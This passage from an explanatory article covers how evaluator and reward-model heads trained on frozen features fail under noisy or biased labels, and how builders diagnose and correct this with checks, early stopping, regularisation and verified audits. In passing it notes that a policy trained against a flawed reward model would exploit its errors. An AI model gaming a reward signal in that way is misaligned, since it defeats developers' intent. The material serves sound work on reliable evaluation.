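*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not produce better language models, and looks for the reason in how optimisation works. Part of the reason is that, in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the difference between each output's reward and the average. Suppose one reward model scores good outputs 0.9 and bad ones 0.1, while another scores them 0.501 and 0.499. Both rank every pair correctly, so they have the same accuracy, but the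 learning signal from the first is 400 times as strong. A less accurate model with larger differences between its scores could therefore train a better policy in the same number of steps.

Some methods, including the one Sahoo and Shenk used, divide these differences by their spread within each group of outputs, which removes the effect of scale. But if the outputs in a group are equally good, dividing by the spread magnifies tiny, meaningless differences between their scores, and the policy learns from the evaluator's errors.

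## How can the failure be diagnosed and prevented?

A developer who sees test accuracy fall has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. A penalty on large weights helps keep the evaluator from memorising label errors, but it can't fix a validation set that contains copies of training cases. Early stopping can pick the worst checkpoint if the validation labels have the same systematic error as the training labels.

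### How each cause changes the curves

The table shows how six measurements usually change as training continues. Label agreement is measured on an ordinary validation set, whose labels come from the same source as the training labels. Accuracy, test loss and AUROC are measured on new cases like those the head will judge in use, with verified labels.

| Cause | Training loss | Training agreement | Label agreement | Accuracy | Test loss | AUROC |
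|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised random errors | Falls | Rises | Falls | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Learned systematic error | Falls | Rises | Rises | Falls | Rises | Usually falls |
| Cases in use differ from training data | Falls | Rises | Rises or levels off | Low, may fall | High | Lower |
| Scores drift past the threshold | Falls | Rises or levels off | Falls | Falls | Rises | Steady |
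| Training cases leak into validation | Falls | Rises | Rises | Level or falls | Level or rises | Level or falls |
| Coding error in the validation metric | Falls | Rises | Seems to rise | Level or falls | Level or rises | Level or falls |

When label agreement and AUROC fall together, memorisation is the likely cause. When accuracy falls but AUROC holds steady, the threshold is the first thing to check. Systematic errors, leaks and coding errors are harder to tell apart because every metric a builder normally records improves and only verified new cases reveal the problem, and a change in the data looks much the same.

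Causes can also occur together. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained linear heads on five frozen image networks to tell human art from the output of two older image generators. Validation accuracy never fell during ten epochs of training. They chose each head's threshold on validation data and kept it fixed. The best head had a balanced accuracy of 99.7% on unseen images from the older generators, but only 78.3% on images from a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, because it missed 43% of the generated images. It wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the human ones.

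AUROC fell much less, from above 0.999 to 0.966, so the head still ranked most generated images above most human ones. If the scores in each group were normally distributed, these figures would imply that a lower threshold could bring balanced accuracy back to about 90%. The builder would need labelled images from the new generator to find that threshold. The other ten points or so were lost because the ranking itself got worse, and changing the threshold can't recover them.

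### Checks that tell the causes apart

A builder who has split the data by individual cases can split it again by problem or by author. If the validation score drops, the earlier score depended partly on material shared between the training and validation sets. Thakur and colleagues set aside 10,000 human artworks for their final test before dividing the rest. They also searched the generated images for near-copies by comparing perceptual hashes, short codes that barely change when an image is slightly altered, and found none. For text, a builder can compare answers after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation, but this will miss reworded copies.

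To test whether a head uses the question when it judges an answer, the builder can pair each answer with a different question. If the head scores the shuffled pairs almost as high as the real ones, it is judging the answer alone. Thakur and colleagues used this kind of comparison to check that their generated images matched their text prompts. The average match score was 28.3 with the right prompts and 7.5 with shuffled ones. Japanese woodblock prints had the highest score of the ten art styles, 30.9, but they also scored 22.6 with shuffled prompts, so most of their high score came from the shared style.

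**Input-blind baselines** are simple rules that ignore the substance of a case, such as always giving the most common verdict or judging by length alone. If the head barely beats them, its accuracy may come from the same cues.

A builder can shuffle the training labels at random and retrain the head. Its agreement with the shuffled labels shows how much it can memorise. Its agreement with the labels on unseen cases should be at chance, and if it isn't, the code that computes the metric is probably wrong. A quicker way to check that code is to give every case the same score. A correct pairwise metric then gives 50%, while one that counts ties as successes gives 100%. To look for leaks, the builder can give every problem one random label before splitting the data and retraining the head. Agreement above chance on unseen cases then means that material from the same problem is on both sides of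 the split.

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, turned random labels into a measurement that runs alongside training. They give a small batch of inputs random labels, take one training step on a copy of the model, and record how far the loss on that batch drops. If $\tilde\Phi$ is this loss, $W_\tau$ the weights at step $\tau$ and $\tilde W_{\tau+1}$ the weights after the trial step, the model's "susceptibility" is the average drop so far:

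$$\zeta(t)=\frac1t\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\bigl[\tilde\Phi(W_\tau)-\tilde\Phi(\tilde W_{\tau+1})\bigr].$$

A model that has learned a good general rule should take longer to fit labels that contradict it. In one test, an image network trained on clean labels took 99 steps to memorise a single deer image labelled "cat", while the same kind of network trained with 50% label noise took two.

Across many image networks trained with 50% label noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong labels that a network had memorised. Among networks with high training accuracy, those with low susceptibility averaged 76% on clean test images, while those with high susceptibility averaged 70.6%. A noisy validation set had to be about ten times larger to predict test accuracy equally well. The method also worked with human label errors. But Forouzesh and colleagues trained whole networks, and a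 head on frozen features may behave differently. Susceptibility also can't show whether a learned rule is true, because a head that has thoroughly learned a labeller's bias may resist random labels very well.

### How many cases need verified labels?

Suppose a person carefully checks the head's verdicts on $n$ randomly chosen new cases, and a share $a$ of them are right. The 95% margin of error is about

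$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 400 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 76% and 84%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one point takes about 6,150.

These figures assume independent cases. If the 400 cases are eight solutions to each of 50 problems, and the head's errors on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the audit is only as precise as one with about 130 independent cases, and the margin of error grows to almost 7 points. If 2% of messages contain an attack, 400 random messages include about eight attacks, far too few to measure how many the head misses, so rare events need a separate sample.

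To find out whether accuracy fell between two checkpoints, a builder needs to check only the cases on which their verdicts differ. Suppose the checkpoints from epochs 5 and 30 disagree on 200 of 4,000 new cases. If the verdicts are yes-or-no, exactly one checkpoint is right on each of those 200. If epoch 5 was right on 130 and epoch 30 on 70, accuracy fell by 60 in 4,000, or 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Checking 200 random cases instead would include only about ten disagreements and give a margin of error of about 3 points.

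Reading the changed cases also helps find the cause. If the later checkpoint's new mistakes have nothing in common, the evaluator has probably memorised random errors. If most of them are long answers, or answers in one notation, it has probably learned a pattern. Cases that changed from right to wrong with scores very close to the threshold suggest drift.

### Early stopping and weight penalties

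Early stopping can only help if the measure that ends training rises and falls with true accuracy. With random label errors, label agreement does this, but noisily. When two checkpoints disagree about a validation case, a wrong label gives the credit to the wrong one. If a share $r$ of the labels is wrong, the better checkpoint's average lead shrinks by a factor of $1-2r$, while the chance variation stays the same. Comparing the two therefore takes

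$$\frac{1}{(1-2r)^2}$$

times as many cases as it would with verified labels. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are wrong.

If the labellers make systematic errors, adding more cases from the same labellers is not enough. Burns and colleagues' experiments suggest this, since stopping training based on ground truth gave different results from stopping based on the labels.

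A penalty on the squared weights (ridge regression when the loss is squared error) limits learning in the weak directions, much as early stopping does. With a penalty of strength $\kappa$, the head learns a share $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$ in a direction with variance $\lambda$. Without a penalty, the share learned by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) matches the two methods by setting $t=1/\kappa$.

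| Method | Share learned, $\lambda=1$ | Share learned, $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty $\kappa=0.3$, full training | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| No penalty, stop at $t=3.3$ | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Penalty $\kappa=0.037$, full training | 0.96 | 0.21 |

In the earlier example with 200 noisy ratings and 100 weak, irrelevant directions, a fully trained head is right on 76% of new cases. With $\kappa=0.3$, it is right on almost all of them. Its scores are about a quarter too small, but this does not change any verdicts.

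Ali and colleagues proved that, at the matched time, early stopping's expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times the ridge penalty's. The bound comes from comparing the two formulas in each direction separately, with $x=\lambda/\kappa$. The share of the truth still missing is $e^{-x}$ with early stopping, which is never more than ridge's $1/(1+x)$. The share of the noise already learned is $1-e^{-x}$ with early stopping, which is at most 1.30 times ridge's $x/(1+x)$. Squared error depends on the square of this share, and 1.30 squared is 1.69.

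Which method is better depends on which directions contain the true signal. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proved that early-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, while ridge can fall further behind as the dataset grows, even with the best penalty. The last row of the table suggests why. To learn 96% of a strong direction, ridge needs such a weak penalty that it also learns 21% of the noise in each weak direction, compared with 3% for early stopping.

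Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, studied the opposite case, where the truth is spread evenly over all the directions. The best penalty is then

$$\kappa^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac pn,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\tau^2$ the expected sum of the squared true weights, $p$ the number of features and $n$ the number of examples. With a penalty at least this strong, the expected error on new cases falls at every step, so there is no late rise and no reason to stop early. Without a penalty, early stopping never quite reaches the same error, except in trivial cases.

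The two results are compatible because ridge can have lower error while early stopping stays within a constant factor of it. Ali and colleagues showed that, for an evenly spread truth, the best stopping time gives at most 1.22 times the error of the best ridge penalty. Stark and Steinberger note that their guarantee fails if the truth lies along the strongest direction. Evaluators whose backbones represent correctness strongly may be closer to that case, which favours early stopping.

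All of this theory is for squared error. With a logistic loss, early stopping and a matching penalty correspond less closely, but Wu and colleagues cite a general result that the weights from the two methods never point more than 45 degrees apart. A small head on stored features trains so quickly that a builder can try both methods and compare them on verified cases. Neither method helps when a label error lies along a strong direction, because both learn strong directions first.

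### Fewer features, dropout and averaging

Limiting the head to the strongest directions is a cruder version of the same idea, since it keeps some directions whole and removes the rest. In Wang and Zhang's experiments with frozen image features and noisy labels, limiting the directions worked much better than the default penalty. But a well-chosen penalty on all the features beat it in all six settings, by 0.6 to 2.7 points, even when they also tuned the penalty of the head with fewer directions. They recommend limiting the directions as a diagnostic. If accuracy on verified cases peaks at an intermediate number of directions, the head is probably using the weaker ones to fit wrong labels.

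The test does not always find such a peak. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using every direction still worked best when 20% of the labels were wrong. When 40% were wrong, removing the weaker directions gained only 1.7 points.

Dropout of a share $q$ of the inputs can have little effect on a linear head. With squared error, it acts on average like penalizing each squared weight by $q/(1-q)$ times its feature's variance. If the features are uncorrelated, every weight shrinks by the same factor, $1-q$, so no verdict changes. If they are correlated but have similar variances, which may be closer to the truth for hidden states, dropout works like an ordinary ridge penalty and suppresses low-variance directions. This may partly explain why its effect varies so much. In Mantha's medical heads, which had hidden layers, the same dropout rate helped with one set of features and hurt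 with another.

Averaging over random seeds can mean averaging the heads' accuracies or averaging their scores. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains five linear heads on each frozen network and averages their accuracies, which gives a steadier measurement but doesn't produce a better head. Averaging scores can help if the heads' errors differ. It does almost nothing for a linear head with a ridge penalty, because the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it from every seed. Heads with hidden layers differ more, but they all learn from the same labels, so averaging can't remove an error they have all learned.

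Combining heads from different layers of a backbone has a similar limit. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) combined heads trained on the intermediate features of an image network. The combined model still reproduced 10% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on data from a different source was 83.2%. Treating suspect examples as unlabelled during head training improved these figures to 8% and 85.2%.

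### Early-learning regularisation

The penalty that Liu and colleagues designed alongside their memorisation theorem holds the model to its early beliefs. For each training example $i$, let $p_i$ be the model's current probabilities for the possible verdicts. The method also stores a target $t_i$, a running average of the model's past probabilities for that example. After each step,

$$t_i\leftarrow\beta\,t_i+(1-\beta)\,p_i,$$

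where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1-p_i\cdot t_i\bigr).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual logistic loss, called cross-entropy when there are several classes, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regulariser. When the current and past probabilities are both high for the same verdict, $p_i\cdot t_i$ is close to 1 and the logarithm becomes very negative, so the model lowers its loss by keeping its earlier verdict.

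Suppose a solution is correct but labelled "incorrect", and both the model and its target give "correct" a probability of 90%. The ordinary loss pushes the score for "correct" down with a strength of 0.9. Since $p_i\cdot t_i=0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, the regulariser pushes the score back up with a strength of $0.4\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is above 2.25, the upward push is stronger and the model does not memorise the wrong label. If the label were right, the ordinary loss would push the score up with a strength of only 0.1. The regulariser would add the same $0.4\gamma$, so correctly labelled examples keep influencing the model after it has learned them.

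When Liu and colleagues trained whole networks on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, the method raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%. The gain was larger, from 80.1% to 90.1%, when 40% of the labels in certain classes were changed to one specific other class. It was smaller, from 69.1% to 72.9%, on a million clothing photos with real label errors.

Li and Wang tested the method in 2026 on frozen DINOv2 features, using a head with one hidden layer. They compared it with plain training and with a filter based on agreement. The filter trains a linear head, keeps the examples whose labels match its predictions, filters once more, and then trains a larger head on the remaining examples. "Similar class" errors replace a label with one that a doctor might confuse with it. The figures are balanced accuracy.

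| Images and label errors | Plain training | Early-learning regularisation | Agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, none | 68.4% | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| Skin lesions, 40% random | 45.4% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| Skin lesions, 40% similar class | 53.6% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Blood cells, 40% random | 89.4% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Blood cells, 40% similar class | 82.3% | 96.3% | 94.6% |

Early-learning regularisation clearly helped against random label errors on frozen features. On the skin lesion data, where class sizes differ greatly, it gained nothing against similar-class errors and lost 5 points when the labels were correct. The filter's advantage on this data also depended on the backbone. With similar-class errors, it scored 6.7 points higher than plain training on ResNet-50 features but 0.3 points lower on features from BiomedCLIP, a medical image network.

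Li and Wang argue that a popular alternative, trusting the examples with the lowest loss, fails on frozen features because the losses of right and wrong labels overlap by 53% to 61%. But in their own comparison, when they picked the same number of examples by loss and by agreement, a larger share of the low-loss examples had correct labels. The shares were 95.2% for loss and 82.2% for agreement with random errors, and 82.2% and 79.2% with similar-class errors.

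Selecting examples by low loss has a more serious drawback when some classes are much rarer than others. In Co-Teaching, two networks choose low-loss examples for each other to train on. On skin lesions with label errors between similar classes, its overall accuracy was 68.1%, but it missed every case of three rarer diagnoses, including a skin cancer. Examples from rare classes tend to have high losses, so the method had stopped training on them. An evaluator meant to detect rare attacks could fail in the same way while its overall accuracy looked acceptable.

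Label errors between similar classes follow a pattern, but they are only a mild test of systematic error, because the mislabelled examples within each class are random and, at a 40% error rate, most labels in each class are still right. If the labels are nearly always wrong for some recognisable kind of case, and the head learns this error early, the regulariser will keep the head from unlearning it. The agreement filter would then discard the few correct labels that contradict the error.

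### Iterative data smoothing

Reward models have a further problem with comparisons that occur only once or twice. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Their choices are partly random, and the probability that a response wins is

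$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards. The first response therefore beats the third with probability 0.73. With probability 0.27 it loses, and the only evidence about the third response is then wrong. The loss on that single comparison keeps falling as the third response's score rises, so a fully trained reward model ranks it infinitely far above the best response. A policy trained against this reward model would choose it.

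Stopping training almost immediately avoids the problem. If all the scores start equal, each response's score after one gradient step is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first response will typically have won about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and lost 269, a balance of +462. The third response has a balance of +1 even after winning its only comparison. The second has −462, although it is as good as the third. One step therefore identifies the best response but doesn't learn the right distances between the scores.

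Iterative data smoothing tries to allow longer training by changing the labels along with the model. After each epoch, every label $y_i$, which starts at 0 or 1, moves part of the way towards the model's current prediction $\hat p_i$:

$$y_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,y_i+\beta\,\hat p_i .$$

When people compare a pair often, the model's scores change quickly and settle near the observed win rate before the labels have moved much. For a rare pair, the scores hardly change at first, so the prediction stays near 0.5 and the label moves towards it. With $\beta=0.7$, a label of 1 falls to 0.65 after one epoch and to about 0.55 after two, so it is already close to the prediction before the model can fit the single comparison.

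Zhu and colleagues tested smoothing on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With standard training, test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. With smoothing, it kept falling until training converged. Policies trained against the smoothed reward models also kept improving on the true reward, while those trained against the standard models got worse after a few thousand steps.

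Several things limit how far these results apply to evaluator heads. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, and the labels were random draws from its preferences, so all the label errors were random by design. Zhu and colleagues do not report freezing the backbone. They also returned to the best checkpoint on a validation set at the end of each epoch, which is a form of early stopping. In their simplified equations, predictions for even frequent pairs drift back to 50% if training never ends. They acknowledge that consistent bias in human preferences, which smoothing does not address, may contribute to the same failures.

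### What verified labels can do about systematic errors

Regularisation alone can't correct a systematic labelling error, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the error from a correct label. Suppose labellers mark all long answers "good". They may be right, or they may be biased and half of those answers may be wrong. The features and labels are identical in both cases, so any given penalty, stopping rule or noise-resistant loss produces the same head in both. A head that is right about every long answer in the first case must therefore be wrong about some of them in the second.

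A regulariser can still favour the truth by luck, if correctness lies along a stronger direction in the features than the bias does. The builder needs information from outside the labels to know whether it does. A few verified cases can be enough, because they only have to distinguish between a small number of candidates. If two checkpoints disagree on 20% of cases and the same one is right every time they disagree, 50 verified cases will include about ten disagreements, all favouring that checkpoint. Detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy takes far more cases.

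Verified cases can also show that the head needs only a small correction. In the earlier example with long wrong answers, a fully trained linear head gives these scores:

| Answer | Share of cases | Score | Verdict at threshold 0 | Verdict at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 20% | 1.6 | Good | Good |
| Correct, short | 30% | 0.6 | Good | Good |
| Wrong, long | 20% | 0.4 | Good | Bad |
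| Wrong, short | 30% | −0.6 | Bad | Bad |

At the usual threshold of 0, the head is right 80% of the time, even though it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Moving the threshold to 0.5 makes it right every time. Forty random verified cases would include about eight long wrong answers and twelve short correct ones, enough to find the gap between their scores. In practice, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap, so the correction would be less precise and need more cases.

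Adjusting the threshold works because the linear head can't reproduce the labellers' rule exactly. A head with a hidden layer could score every correct answer and every long wrong answer as 1, and then no threshold could separate them. The builder would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint or correct the labels and train again.

When moving the threshold isn't enough, the builder can fit a small second model to the verified cases, with the head's score and one or two suspected causes of bias, such as length, as inputs. A model with three adjustable numbers can hardly memorise 400 verdicts. Training a new linear head with 4,096 features on the verified cases alone would bring back the original problem unless the builder used a strong penalty.

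A verified set this small will miss rare patterns. If an error affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 400 will almost certainly contain some of them. If it affects one case in a thousand, there is a 67% chance that the sample contains none. Such a rare error hardly matters until the head's score is used as the reward for training a policy. The builder then has to keep verifying fresh samples of the policy's outputs throughout training.
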